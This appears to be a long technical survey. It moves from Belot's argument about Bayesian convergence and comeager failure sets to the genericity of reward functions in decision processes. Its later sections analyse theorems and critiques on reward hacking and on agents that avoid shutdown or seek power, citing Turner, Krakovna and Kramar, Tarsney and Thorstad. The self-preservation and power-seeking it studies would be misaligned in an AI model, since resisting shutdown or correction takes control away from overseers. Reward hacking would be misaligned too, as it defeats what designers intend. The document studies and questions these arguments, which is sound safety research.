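Belot considers hypotheses like "the sequence is eventually zero", meaning that it contains only finitely many ones. The set of such sequences is countable, because each consists of a finite string followed by zeros. It is also dense, since any finite string can continue with zeros forever. The same string can also continue with infinitely many ones, so no finite amount of data settles whether the hypothesis is true.

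An agent who takes the question seriously should therefore never settle it permanently. Belot calls a prior open-minded about a hypothesis if, whatever data the agent has seen so far, some further data would bring their credence in the hypothesis to at least one half and other data would bring that credence below one half.

For example, suppose a fair coin decides which of two machines produces the sequence. Machine A tosses a fair coin forever. Machine B also tosses a fair coin, but before each toss it has a 50% chance of breaking down, after which it produces only zeros. The sequence is eventually zero with probability zero if machine A produces it, and with probability one if machine B does. The agent's credence in the hypothesis therefore equals their credence that machine B is running, which starts at 50%.

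If the first ten digits are zeros, this credence rises to about 99.9%. If the eleventh digit is a one, it drops to about 0.05%, since machine B would have had to survive eleven chances to break down. Twelve more zeros raise it to 57%. In general, a one in position m reduces the odds of machine B to 1 in 2ᵐ, and another m + 1 zeros make it the more likely machine again. The prior is open-minded because the credence can always rise or fall in this way.

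Belot calls a sequence a flummoxer if it makes the agent switch sides infinitely often. To show that the flummoxers are comeager for any open-minded prior, let Sₖ be the set of sequences that make the agent switch at least k times. Sₖ is open, because k switches take only finitely many digits, and every sequence that starts with those digits produces the same switches. It is dense, because an open-minded agent can still switch k times after any finite string. The flummoxers are the sequences that belong to Sₖ for every k, so they are comeager. The agent converges on none of them, yet by Lévy's theorem it must give the set of flummoxers probability zero.

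Belot also proves that every prior, open-minded or not, has an infinite, dense failure set on such a question. For example, an agent who is sure that machine A is running always rejects the hypothesis, so they are wrong about exactly those sequences that are eventually zero. This failure set is countable and therefore meager. Giving machine B some probability fixes all of these failures but creates a comeager set of new ones. By the topological standard, the agent who rules out machine B does better than the open-minded agent.

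The same difficulty affects methods that don't use probability, because any rule for guessing from finite strings can be wrong forever on some sequences. Belot objects that only Bayesians have to be certain of success. I may like a prior and still suspect that I could be wrong in the long run, but a Bayesian can't consistently suspect this about a question of this kind. Belot calls this certainty "orgulity", an old word for pride.

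Belot anticipates two replies. The first is that an agent may ignore the sequences in the failure set because they are far-fetched sceptical scenarios, like being deceived by a demon. Belot answers that the data eventually rule out every false sequence, so nothing stays hidden from the agent. The second is that open-minded priors are irrational. In response, Belot imagines recording, second by second, which of two points on Saturn's moon Hyperion is closer to the centre of Saturn. If the moon's rotation might be chaotic but might also have a very complicated period, it seems odd to require that some finite record permanently settle whether the sequence is periodic.

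A related problem affects every prior, open-minded or not. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of snow each day for the next day. On days with a forecast of at least 50%, the average forecast should approach the actual frequency of snow. The same should hold on days with a lower forecast. Philip Dawid proved that every Bayesian forecaster is certain this will happen. But if it snows exactly when the forecast is below 50%, enough such days will make any forecaster's record inaccurate. Every forecaster therefore fails this test for a comeager set of weather sequences.

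### Why Belot uses category

Besides the lack of a natural measure on spaces of hypotheses, Zaffora Blando gives another reason for Belot's use of category: it doesn't depend on any particular agent's degrees of belief. The only measure in Lévy's theorem is the agent's own prior, which always gives the failure set probability zero, so a critic who calls the failure set large needs some other standard.

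Category provides a standard independent of the agent's prior, but someone else's probability distribution would too. Independence alone therefore doesn't single out category. In the topology used here, two sequences are close if they share a long initial segment. This is a reasonable way to describe what an agent can learn from finite data, but it doesn't determine which sequences are likely to occur.

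### Requiring modesty or permitting it

Jessi Cisewski and colleagues replied in 2018 that the topological standard is itself extreme. On their reading, Belot's argument requires that nobody give probability one to a meager set, and perhaps also that everyone give probability zero to every meager set. The weaker requirement rules out the belief that a coin is fair, since the sequences that obey the law of large numbers form a meager set of probability one. It also rules out every other prior that Lévy's theorem covers, because each gives probability one to some meager set.

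Under the stronger requirement, an agent must give every meager set probability zero. The agent must then be certain, before seeing any data, that the frequency of ones will swing forever between values near 0 and values near 1, as it does in a topologically typical sequence. This certainty is at least as dogmatic as anything Belot objects to.

In *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* (2019), Nielsen and Stewart answer that this reply doesn't address Belot's claim. On their reading, he claims only that agents may sometimes doubt that they will converge, not that they must. His objection then needs only one reasonable agent who assigns positive probability to a comeager failure set, because Lévy's theorem rules out every such agent. The objection still allows an agent to believe that a coin is fair.

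This reading fits Belot's conclusion that Bayesianism forbids a reasonable modesty. It makes the argument harder to refute but also reduces the role of category. If doubt only has to be permissible, we could make the same complaint about a small failure set. Comeagerness matters only if it makes doubt more reasonable, which is the point in dispute.

### Dropping countable additivity

Nielsen and Stewart compare Belot's argument to a puzzle by the probabilist Bruno de Finetti about a lottery with one ticket for every whole number, in which each ticket has the same chance of winning. Probabilities are normally countably additive, which means that the probability that one of countably many mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. The tickets' chances should therefore add up to 1, since one ticket must win, but they add up to infinity if each chance is positive and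 to zero if each is zero. De Finetti thought that a rational person could believe in such a lottery, so he required additivity only for finitely many events.

Elga's *Bayesian Humility* (2016) uses the same idea to answer Belot. Lévy's theorem requires countable additivity, so Bayesians who reject countable additivity are free to doubt that they will converge.

For example, suppose machine C draws a whole number N from de Finetti's lottery, tosses a fair coin N times and then produces zeros forever. Each value of N has probability zero, so the probability that N is below a million is also zero. The first million digits therefore have exactly the same probabilities as a million tosses of a fair coin, and the same is true for any other finite number of digits. Yet the sequence is certain to be eventually zero. If an agent thinks machines A and C are equally likely to be running, no data will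 ever help them tell the two apart. Their credence that the sequence is eventually zero will stay at 50% forever, and they know in advance that it won't converge to the truth.

The proof of Lévy's theorem fails at the step that approximates H by a set F. For this agent, no set that depends on finitely many digits closely approximates the set of sequences that are eventually zero.

Elga's example concerns the hypothesis that the frequency of ones tends to 0.9. Cisewski and colleagues disputed its details because the proof conditions on events of probability zero, and they offered a corrected version in which the credence stays at one half. They also objected that Elga's agent is modest about this hypothesis but not about others. Nielsen and Stewart replied that one case is enough if modesty only has to be permissible. They also proved a stronger result by constructing finitely additive priors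 that give positive probability to every comeager failure set.

Their simplest construction mixes an ordinary prior with a finitely additive probability U that assigns 1 to every comeager set and either 0 or 1 to every other set. Another construction extends any assignment of probabilities to finite strings so that every comeager set has probability 1. An agent can therefore give every finite string the same probability as someone who believes the coin is fair, and still be certain that the frequency of ones will never converge.

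Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2020), in *Deceptive Credences*, object that these agents aren't modest in any useful sense. They call a credence deceptive if it converges to certainty in something false. Suppose a prior gives half its weight to a fair coin and half to U, and let H be the hypothesis that the frequency of ones swings forever between values near 0 and values near 1. The agent starts with 50% credence in H, all of it from U. But U gives each finite string probability 0 or 1, so it gives probability 1 only to the initial segments of one particular sequence. As soon as the data depart from that sequence, U is ruled out, only the fair coin remains, and the agent's credence in H drops permanently to zero.

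If H is true, the agent will thus become certain that H is false, unless the data follow that one sequence forever. The agent initially gives this outcome a probability of 50%, but once certain, they act just as they would if the certainty were correct. Nothing in their experience distinguishes a false certainty from a correct one.

The construction that keeps the probabilities of all finite strings has a different drawback. Its agent is certain of H from the start and stays certain whatever the data are. If we mix its prior with an ordinary one that gives finite strings the same probabilities, the credence in H never moves from its starting value, as with machines A and C. The resulting agent is not deceived, but it can't learn anything about H.

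A single consistent example is enough to show that modesty is consistent with finitely additive Bayesianism, so these objections don't refute that claim. But they weaken it as a defence of modesty, because in these examples the agent's doubts come from a part of the prior that either disappears when the data arrive or can't change in response to them.

Some replies change the framework in other ways. Brian Weatherson represents an agent's opinion by a set of priors instead of a single prior. Simon Huttegger's 2015 reply, which Zaffora Blando summarizes, uses a metric Boolean algebra to avoid distinctions between events that only infinitely many observations could tell apart. In this algebra, the distance between two events is the probability that exactly one of them happens, and events at distance zero count as the same. The failure set has probability zero, so it counts as the impossible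 event.

But which events count as the same depends on the prior. An agent who is sure that machine A is running counts "the sequence is eventually zero" as the same event as the impossible event, but an agent who gives machine B a 50% chance doesn't. Huttegger's approach is appealing if we think the difference between such events is meaningless, but it won't reassure someone who worries that the prior ignores real possibilities.

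### When success is topologically typical

Zaffora Blando asks how common the problem Belot raises is, leaving aside whether he is right. The answer depends on how hard it would be to settle the agent's question with finite data. The positive results all assume that the prior has full support, meaning that it gives every finite string positive probability. Without this assumption, convergence can fail even on easy questions. For example, an agent who is certain that the first digit is 1 will not converge to the truth about that digit if it turns out to be 0.

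| What data can do | Example | Where an agent with full support converges |
|---|---|---|
| Settle the question after a fixed number of digits | Is the third digit a one? | On every sequence |
| Prove or refute the hypothesis at some point | Is there a one anywhere? | On a comeager set |
| Lead a suitable method to the right answer after finitely many changes of mind | Is there exactly one one? | On a comeager set |
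| Support a true hypothesis in the limit, but not always expose a false one | Is the sequence eventually zero? | Depends on the prior |

More generally, an agent with full support converges to the truth on every sequence when estimating a continuous quantity, such as the number between 0 and 1 whose binary digits it is reading. All sequences that share a long enough start with the true one have nearly the same value, so the agent's estimate, which is an average over them, must be close to the truth.

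The next two rows of the table cover what Zaffora Blando calls Baire class 1 functions. These can be discontinuous, but by a theorem of Baire only on a meager set, and the same averaging argument works everywhere else. For example, an agent who believes a coin is fair will always be certain that a one appears somewhere in the sequence, which is wrong only if every digit is zero. The largest gap between any two prices in a share's history is also in this class.

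"Eventually zero" belongs to Baire class 2. It is discontinuous at every sequence, because any finite start can be extended to a sequence that is eventually zero or to one that is not, so the averaging argument gives no information. The agent who is sure that machine A is running still converges on a comeager set, while the one who assigns machine B positive probability converges only on a meager set. A complex question therefore allows failure on a comeager set but does not guarantee it.

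Zaffora Blando also shows that an agent can fail to converge on a comeager set of sequences without being open-minded. For any computable prior with full support, the agent converges only on a meager set when asked whether the sequence is Martin-Löf random, which is a Baire class 2 question. A sequence is Martin-Löf random, a standard definition of randomness from computability theory, if it passes every test of the following kind. A test is a list of open sets, which a computer program can generate, such that the nth set has probability at most 1/2ⁿ. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to every set in the list. For a fair coin, the nth set could be the set of sequences whose first n digits are zeros, and then only the sequence of all zeros fails.

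The random sequences have probability one, so the agent is always certain that the sequence is random, and it is wrong whenever the sequence is non-random. The non-random sequences are comeager, because a single universal test detects all of them and each of its open sets is dense. Similar questions exist at every higher level of complexity.

### Which sequences lead to the truth

Lévy's theorem shows that success has probability one but doesn't identify any sequence on which the agent succeeds. Zaffora Blando uses computability theory to identify such sequences for large classes of questions at once.

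A sequence is Kurtz random relative to a prior if it belongs to every open set that has probability one and that a program can list. On any such sequence, the agent converges to the true value of every quantity that a program can, with probability one, approximate from the digits. The set of Kurtz random sequences has probability one, and if the prior has full support, it is also comeager. For such a prior, convergence is therefore typical in both the measure-theoretic and the topological sense, and the same set of sequences works for all of these quantities.

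Zaffora Blando uses 1-generic sequences for the computable counterparts of Baire class 1 functions. A sequence is 1-generic if, for every open set that a program can list, the sequence either belongs to the set or has a finite initial segment that no member of the set shares. An agent whose prior has full support converges on every 1-generic sequence, and these sequences form a comeager set.

But a fair coin has probability zero of producing a 1-generic sequence. For any position n, there is an open set of sequences in which, at some point after n, more than 99% of the digits so far are ones. Any finite start can be extended to a sequence in this set, so every 1-generic sequence belongs to it. Since this holds for every n, the frequency of ones in a 1-generic sequence can't converge to one half, whereas for a fair coin it does so with probability one. Someone who expects fair coin tosses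 therefore learns nothing about their own prospects from a guarantee that covers only 1-generic sequences, even though those sequences are topologically typical, and has to rely on Lévy's theorem instead.

### From comeager failure to expected failure

Belot's argument would be more worrying if a comeager failure set gave an agent some reason to expect failure. Nielsen and Stewart are sympathetic to the view that it doesn't, and write that the argument still needs an explanation of when and why confidence should follow topological typicality. Huttegger, as quoted by Zaffora Blando, thinks that topology is about closeness and limits while probability is about rational belief, and that we therefore shouldn't expect a general principle connecting them.

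The example with machines A and B supports this. The agent switches back to machine B only if a one in some position m is followed by a run of at least m + 1 zeros, which is longer than the whole sequence up to that point. If the digits come from a fair coin, the chance that this ever happens after position 20 is less than one in four million. With a biased coin, the agent may take longer to stop switching, but the probability that it switches infinitely often is still zero. This conclusion doesn't depend on the agent's prior. An outsider who knows the coin's bias would reach it too, even though the failure set is comeager.

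Failure would be likely if an adversary chose the digits. Someone who knew the prior could wait for the agent to settle on an answer and then supply digits that reversed that answer, as Bob does in the Banach–Mazur game. Even then, the runs of zeros would have to keep doubling in length. After the 1 in position 11, it would take about 14 billion digits to move the agent's credence 30 times above one half and back down.

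Belot also argues that failure is likely. A topologically typical distribution gives any fixed meager set probability zero, so it gives probability one to the failure set of any given open-minded prior. But we would need a reason to think the distribution behind the data is topologically typical. In the example, such a distribution would have to keep producing runs of zeros longer than everything that came before them.

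A result David Freedman proved in the 1960s, which Belot also cites, shows why we can't assume this. Suppose a statistician wants to learn the chances of infinitely many possible outcomes, such as the different numbers of calls a switchboard might receive in an hour. For a comeager set of priors, the statistician converges to the truth only if the true chances belong to a meager set, even though these priors give positive probability to every open set of hypotheses. But Freedman also found priors that converge whatever the true chances are, and a statistician can choose one of those.

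## From 2019: generic reward functions in finite decision processes

In a decision process with finitely many states, a goal is a finite list of numbers, and the problems that infinite sequences caused for Bayesian agents mostly disappear. Ties between policies, for instance, are exceptional both topologically and in measure. But topological genericity can't settle whether most goals favour avoiding shutdown, and the probability that a goal does so depends on how the agent gets it.

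### Ties between policies

A finite decision process has only finitely many deterministic policies. With three states and two actions in each, for example, there are 2³ = 8. For a given discount rate and starting state, a policy's value is the sum of the rewards weighted by its visit distribution, so two policies with different visit distributions f and g are equally good only if

(f₁ − g₁)r₁ + (f₂ − g₂)r₂ + (f₃ − g₃)r₃ = 0,

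which is the equation of a plane through the origin. There are 28 pairs of policies and three starting states, so at most 84 planes contain all the ties.

Turner and colleagues' result on weighted sums of rewards implies that these ties have probability zero under any distribution with a density. They are also nowhere dense, because finitely many planes form a closed set that contains no nonempty open set. So the reward functions with a unique optimal visit distribution at every state form an open dense set of full measure. Randomized policies add no exceptions because their visit distributions are mixtures of those of deterministic policies.

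For any fixed discount rate, almost every goal has a unique optimum, but it is false that almost every goal has a unique optimum at every discount rate. Suppose an agent chooses between a path that pays 5 once and then 1 per step forever, and a path that pays 2 per step forever. An impatient agent prefers the first path and a patient one prefers the second. At a discount rate of 0.75, both are worth 8. Small changes to the rewards move this rate slightly but don't remove the tie, so an open set of goals has a tie at some discount rate. If each path's first reward and its later per-step reward are all independent draws from the same continuous distribution, half of all goals have such a tie.

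A unique optimum is more useful if it remains optimal despite small errors in the rewards. Boone and Gaujal (2025), in *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes*, study algorithms that learn to maximize average reward from experience. They call an action in a given state weakly optimal if taking it once and acting optimally afterwards loses no reward in the long run. A decision process is non-degenerate if every sufficiently small change in the rewards leaves the set of weakly optimal actions unchanged. Their results require non-degeneracy, and they report that "almost-all" decision processes satisfy it.

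For fixed transition probabilities, the test for semi-algebraic sets shows that non-degenerate reward functions are generic in both senses. Finitely many polynomial conditions determine which reward functions make a given action weakly optimal. Non-degeneracy fails only on the boundaries of these sets, and the boundary of a semi-algebraic set has lower dimension. But the difference between actions can be tiny. If one action yields a reward 50% of the time and another 50.1%, the process may be non-degenerate, but an algorithm needs millions of trials to tell the two apart.

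### A fixed goal in a random environment

Harwood and colleagues instead fix the reward function and vary the environment. They prove that almost every environment has a unique optimal policy and that every deterministic policy is optimal in the same share of environments. With two states and two actions there are four policies, so each is optimal in a quarter of the space of transition probabilities. To show that any two policies have equal shares, they swap the effects of the two policies' actions in each state where the policies differ. The swap preserves volume and turns an environment where the first policy is optimal into one where the second is. Learning which policy is optimal therefore provides n log₂ m bits of information about a uniformly random environment with n states and m actions, or 2 bits in the two-state, two-action case.

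The result does not directly apply to shutdown. In almost every environment, all transition probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, but an agent that has shut down for good stays in the same state with probability exactly 1. The machine with an "off" state from the start of this report is therefore in the exceptional set, which is null. Theorems about shutdown concern environments in this set, which people care about for other reasons.

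### Unhackable pairs of rewards

Designers often train an agent on a proxy, a reward function that stands in for what they want. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward function hackable if some change of policy increases value under one and decreases it under the other, and unhackable otherwise. A trivial reward function, which gives every policy the same value, is unhackable when paired with any other.

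"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that if the agent can use any stationary policy, including randomized ones, the two reward functions in a non-trivial unhackable pair must rank all policies identically. The same holds after excluding policies that do badly on the proxy or randomize a lot, because the proof only requires the remaining policies to have some volume in the space of policies.

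The size of the set of unhackable pairs follows from Skalse and colleagues' theorem, though they don't calculate it. Let d be the number of independent directions in which the policies' visit counts can differ. Only the part of a reward function that lies along these directions affects the ranking of policies, and we can write this part as a list of d numbers. Value is linear in visit counts, so two non-trivial reward functions rank all policies identically only if one list is a positive multiple of the other. Choosing such a pair takes d + 1 numbers, d for the first list and one for the multiple. Choosing an arbitrary pair takes 2d. If d is at least 2, d + 1 is less than 2d, so the non-trivial unhackable pairs form a set of lower dimension. Pairs with a trivial member need at most d numbers. Hackability is therefore generic in both the topological and the measure-theoretic sense.

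With s states and m actions in each, d is s(m − 1), which equals 1 only if there is one state with two actions. In that case, two reward functions are unhackable whenever they favour the same action. If the rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, this happens with probability 1/2.

The theorem also depends on which policies the agent can use. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms. If the true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, the eight combinations all have different totals, and the closest totals differ by 0.5. Any proxy within 0.1 of each true reward therefore ranks the combinations in the same order. So if the robot can't randomize, the unhackable pairs contain an open set, and hackability is not generic.

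Suppose that the robot can randomize and that the proxy reward is 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2.1 for the kitchen. Cleaning only the kitchen has a true reward of 2 and a proxy reward of 2.1. Cleaning the bedroom, and also the attic with probability 0.55, has an expected reward of 2.05 under both functions. The pair is hackable, but a robot that chose the kitchen over this plan would lose only 0.05 in true reward.

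Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned reward functions are "almost certainly hackable" and therefore not safe to optimize. The dimension count supports the claim that they are hackable, but not the claim that they are unsafe. If every proxy reward is within ε of the true one, optimizing the proxy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). For rewards between 0 and 1, a discount rate γ of 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.2, compared with a maximum possible value of 100. The danger is that a learned reward function may be badly wrong in states that were rare in its training data, and genericity has no bearing on how likely that is. Skalse and colleagues also caution that a hackable pair doesn't guarantee hacking. Their definition includes harmless reversals, such as a dishwashing robot neglecting an opportunity to solve climate change.

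### Shutdown or a room with two doors

Suppose an agent can either shut itself down or enter a room with two doors. If it enters the room, it must eventually go through one of the doors, and it can't come back. It receives a reward of a per step after shutdown, b per step behind the first door, and c per step behind the second. If it cares only about its long-run average reward, shutting down is best exactly when a is greater than both b and c.

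Every goal close enough to (1, 0, 0) favours shutdown, and every goal close enough to (0, 1, 0) favours the room. The set of goals favouring each option therefore contains an open set, so neither set is meager or comeager. A topologically generic goal has no tie for first place, but Baire category can't determine which option it favours.

Counting does favour the room, since three different numbers can be assigned to a, b and c in six ways, and a gets the largest in two of them. Shutdown is also best with probability 1/3 if the rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. But if a is uniform between 2 and 3, while b and c are uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown is always best. This distribution has a density, so we can't dismiss it as degenerate. By mixing it with other distributions, we can make the density positive everywhere and give shutdown any probability of being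 best strictly between 0 and 1.

Turner and colleagues' measure of power also depends on the distribution. They define an agent's power in a state as the best value it could achieve from there, averaged over goals. They leave out the reward for the current state and rescale the result to a reward per step. If all three rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a, and the room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of b and c. If a is instead uniform between 2 and 3, shutdown has a power of 2.5.

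More power doesn't always make an action more likely to be optimal. In another of their examples, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 but is optimal with probability only 1/3, because the more powerful state is a detour for most goals. The other action leads to a state with power 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3.

### Orbit majority

Turner and colleagues avoid relying on a single distribution by comparing each goal with its own permutations. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions formed by permuting its values among the states. They say that one option is at least as good as another for "most" goals if, in every orbit, the first option is strictly better under at least as many reward functions as the second is. Distributions over reward functions also have orbits, formed by permuting the states in the same way.

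Their main theorem concerns agents that maximize average reward, and compares two sets of long-run behaviours, such as staying in one state forever or cycling between several. Suppose that swapping some pairs of states turns every behaviour in the smaller set into one in the larger set, and that no other behaviour worth considering visits the states these sets use. Then in every orbit, at least as many goals have an optimal behaviour only in the larger set as have one only in the smaller set. For many goals, the best behaviour may still lie outside both sets.

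In the example, shutdown is best for the goal (3, 2, 1). Swapping a and b gives (2, 3, 1), which favours the room. The same swap turns every goal that favours shutdown into one that favours the room, and it never turns two different goals into the same one. So in every orbit, at least as many goals favour the room as favour shutdown. Swapping a and c gives a second, separate set of goals that favour the room, so in the example twice as many goals favour the room as favour shutdown.

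With n alternatives to shutdown instead of two, there are n such swaps, and shutdown is best for at most 1/(n + 1) of the permutations. If an agent had 1,000 other states in which it could stay forever, shutdown would be best for at most one permutation in 1,001. Turner and colleagues apply their theorem to the video game Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single "game over" state and staying alive keeps thousands of other long-run behaviours available.

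Orbit majorities don't combine as comeager sets and sets of full measure do. Even if each of several properties holds for most goals, most goals may not have all of them. In the example, four of the six permutations make something other than shutdown best, and four make something other than the first door best, but only two do both. Turner and colleagues make the same point about comparisons of power between three states.

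Turner and colleagues note that calling an orbit majority "most" gives each member of the orbit equal weight, although some members may be likelier than others. A majority is therefore not itself a probability, but they prove that it becomes a statement about probability if permuting the states leaves the distribution unchanged, as it does when the rewards are independent and identically distributed. The distribution that always favours shutdown does not meet this condition. Its orbit has three members, one for each state that could get the rewards between 2 and 3. Two of them favour the room, as the theorem requires, but an agent whose goal comes from the third always shuts down.

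The 2019 paper acknowledges that AI designers try to specify good reward functions, which gives us information about which permutations are likely. It suggests that designers may still find it hard to specify reward functions that don't reward seeking power. In his later dissertation, Turner writes that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", because most goals conflict with ours. This claim requires a probability distribution over goals, which the theorem does not supply. The dissertation also extends the theorem to many agents that don't act optimally, as long as changing their parameters can redirect them towards different outcomes.

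### Goals that fit the training data

Training rules out many goals, so a count over all reward functions may include goals that no trained agent would have. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore count only what they call training-compatible goals, those under which everything the agent does in training is optimal.

The agent then enters a new state, where it can shut down or go on to other states it never saw in training. Permuting the rewards of unseen states doesn't affect whether a goal fits the training data, so the swapping argument still works. If there are n unseen states that the agent can reach and keep returning to, at least n/(n + 1) of the permutations favour avoiding shutdown. With 99 such states, this is 99%. The proof assumes that all rewards are non-negative, that the discount rate is close enough to 1,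 and that the agent can't get back to any state it saw in training.

In this model the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. In the example with two doors, if the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and the discount rate is 0.99, a unit of b counts about 100 times as much as a unit of a, because the agent keeps receiving b. Ignoring the time spent in the room, this lowers the probability that shutdown is best from 1/3 to about 1 in 30,000, without any change in the distribution of rewards.

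To get a prediction from the permutation argument, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent's goal is drawn uniformly from the training-compatible set. No such draw exists, because doubling every reward in a compatible goal gives another compatible goal, so the set is unbounded. But any distribution that treats the unseen states symmetrically would also give the prediction.

The symmetry itself is harder to defend. Krakovna and Kramar illustrate their definition with CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. If the agent's rewards for unseen states had been drawn arbitrarily, it would probably have behaved more erratically. Instead, it seems to have extended a simple pattern from training, and under such a pattern the reward for shutdown might be very different from the rewards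 for other unseen states.

Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of goal among the simplifying assumptions they would like others to relax. Even without this assumption, if training never involves shutdown, good behaviour in training gives us no direct evidence about how the agent values shutdown. Designers can undercut even this weaker point by including shutdown in training, and then the theorem no longer applies.

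### Power over outcomes

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) drops the assumption that agents add up rewards over time. Instead, an agent has a utility for each final outcome and maximizes expected utility. Each option gives it access to a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. An option gives the agent more power if this set is larger in some sense.

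Tarsney calls an agent random if its utility function comes from a distribution that meets three conditions. Permuting the outcomes must not change the distribution, every set of utility functions with positive volume must have positive probability, and the agent must almost surely care about something. The table gives the results for four definitions of "more power".

| Option X gives more power than option Y if | A random agent |
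|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y does, and others | is more likely to choose X |
| Y's lotteries all lie in the interior of X's set | chooses X with probability 1 |
| X offers every lottery in a permuted copy of Y's set, and others | is at least as likely to choose X |
| A permuted copy of Y's set lies in the interior of X's set | is more likely to choose X |

Unlike the power-seeking results above, the result in the second row doesn't need the assumption that the distribution is symmetric. If a lottery is in the interior of X's set, an agent with X can shift a little probability from any outcome to any other, and so can improve on the lottery unless it is indifferent between all the outcomes. For example, suppose Y gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3, while X lets the agent choose any probabilities of at least 20%. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all three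 outcomes prefers X. The goals of indifferent agents form a line in goal space. This line is null and nowhere dense, so preferring X is generic in both senses.

Tarsney argues that survival usually gives an agent more power, at least in the sense of the first row. An agent that no longer exists can't influence anything, so it faces a single lottery. A surviving agent could generally get the same lottery by doing nothing, and could choose many others instead. In the example of the two doors, a third of goals favour shutdown because shutdown is an outcome with its own reward, which an agent that enters the room can never get. In Tarsney's argument, the agent cares about outcomes in the world, and shutdown only takes away its influence over them. Whether a preference for shutdown is rare or almost impossible therefore depends on whether agents can value shutdown for its own sake.

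These comparisons don't cover every choice. Suppose there are three outcomes. One option lets the agent veto an outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. If the utilities are 1, 1 and 0, the veto is worth 1 and the boost 4/5. If they are 1, 0 and 0, the veto is worth 1/2 and the boost 3/5. In general, the veto is better when the middle utility is more than a third of the way from the lowest to the highest. This has probability 2/3 if the utilities are independent and uniform, but other distributions that meet Tarsney's conditions can bring it arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. Tarsney uses choices of this kind to prove that no ranking of all options by power predicts what random agents tend to do.

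Most real choices close off some possibilities and open up others, so Tarsney concludes that the results may have limited predictive value. The main exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power is attractive under nearly any goal, unless the agent expects to do very well without it or would have to give up a lot to try for it. Tarsney also points out that people worried about catastrophe don't need precise predictions, because even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is alarming. But accepting even this figure would require a reason to think that the agent's goals are anything like random, and Tarsney doesn't claim to give one.

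### Thorstad's objections

Power-seeking theorems often appear in arguments that AI could permanently disempower humanity. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that these theorems prove too little to support that conclusion. The argument requires agents that are likely to seek power to a catastrophic degree, but Turner and colleagues' theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Their further claim that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense is only a conjecture. An agent could also keep its options open to help people or to drink green tea.

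Tarsney's result on near-absolute power fills part of this gap, since it applies to extreme amounts of power. But it doesn't show that one agent's gain is another's loss. In Tarsney's example, friends are ordering a pizza, and each would go along with whatever toppings any other suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict requires agents that want different things and won't defer to each other.

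Thorstad also calls permutations "motivationally inert". An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down. Most permutations of its values would lead it to do something else, but the agent acts only on the values it has. Thorstad suggests that the most natural reading of the theorem is that such an agent is lucky, because slightly different training could easily have given it one of the other permutations. Thorstad finds this hard to assess.

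The objection is decisive if we already know the agent's goal. Turner and colleagues are partly concerned with cases in which we don't, and there counting permutations can be informative even if they are not equally likely. Suppose an agent has n alternatives to shutdown, and no permutation of its goal is more than k times as likely as any other. The probability that shutdown is best is then at most k/(k + n). With two alternatives and k = 10, the bound is 83%, which is almost useless. With 1,000 alternatives and the same k, it is about 1%, and k would have to reach 1,000 for the bound to reach 50%. Turner and colleagues ask whether a million possible swaps would create a stronger incentive than one, and under this assumption they would. But designers who train agents to accept shutdown are trying to make k very large, and the theorem does not limit how well they can succeed.

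The bound also depends on n, and Thorstad's "Dreamland" objection targets this dependence. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can only count sheep. It can move freely between these states but never leave. If Dreamland has 98 states and the only alternatives are the two doors, the best of the 100 end states is in Dreamland for 98% of permutations, so most goals now favour going there. Thorstad says that if Turner and colleagues accept this result, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. They could reject it because the agent would see that all these states are much alike, but then they would give up the kind of counting that made shutdown look unlikely.

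Rejecting it is more plausible, and Thorstad has some sympathy for that response too. If all the states in Dreamland have the same reward, the example has three rewards again and shutdown is best for a third of permutations. But the two doors might also lead to similar places. If b and c are always equal, only two rewards are left and shutdown is best for half of permutations. So we can't tell how many goals favour shutdown just by counting the states in a diagram. We also need to know which differences between states a goal is likely to depend on.

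Tarsney's second definition of power avoids this problem because it doesn't count states. If an agent cares only about the outside world, all 98 states in Dreamland give it the same lottery over what happens outside. It prefers to stay out whenever that lottery lies in the interior of the set of lotteries it could choose from by staying out, however many states Dreamland has. An agent that cares about something inside Dreamland, such as counting sheep, might still go in.

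## Utility functions over a continuum of outcomes: how the verdict depends on the topology

The Dreamland example shows that a count can depend heavily on how we divide the world into states. If outcomes form a continuum, such as all possible temperatures of a room, there are no separate states to count. We then have to define "most utility functions" using a measure, prevalence or category, and category requires a choice of topology. This choice matters even for a set that is easy to describe, such as the utility functions whose best outcome is the one humans consider worst.

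### Close to human values, with a peak in the wrong place

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Winter Cross and colleagues imagine researchers who train a powerful agent, check that its utility function g is close to the human one, f, and then let it optimize the world. In the continuous model, a state of the world is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, and f and g are continuous functions with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The researchers draw states at random from a distribution with a density. The agent passes if the probability that f and g differ by more than α is less than β, and any g that passes is a proxy for f. A proxy is catastrophic if, for every method of optimization, expected human utility falls to its minimum as the agent's optimizing power grows without limit.

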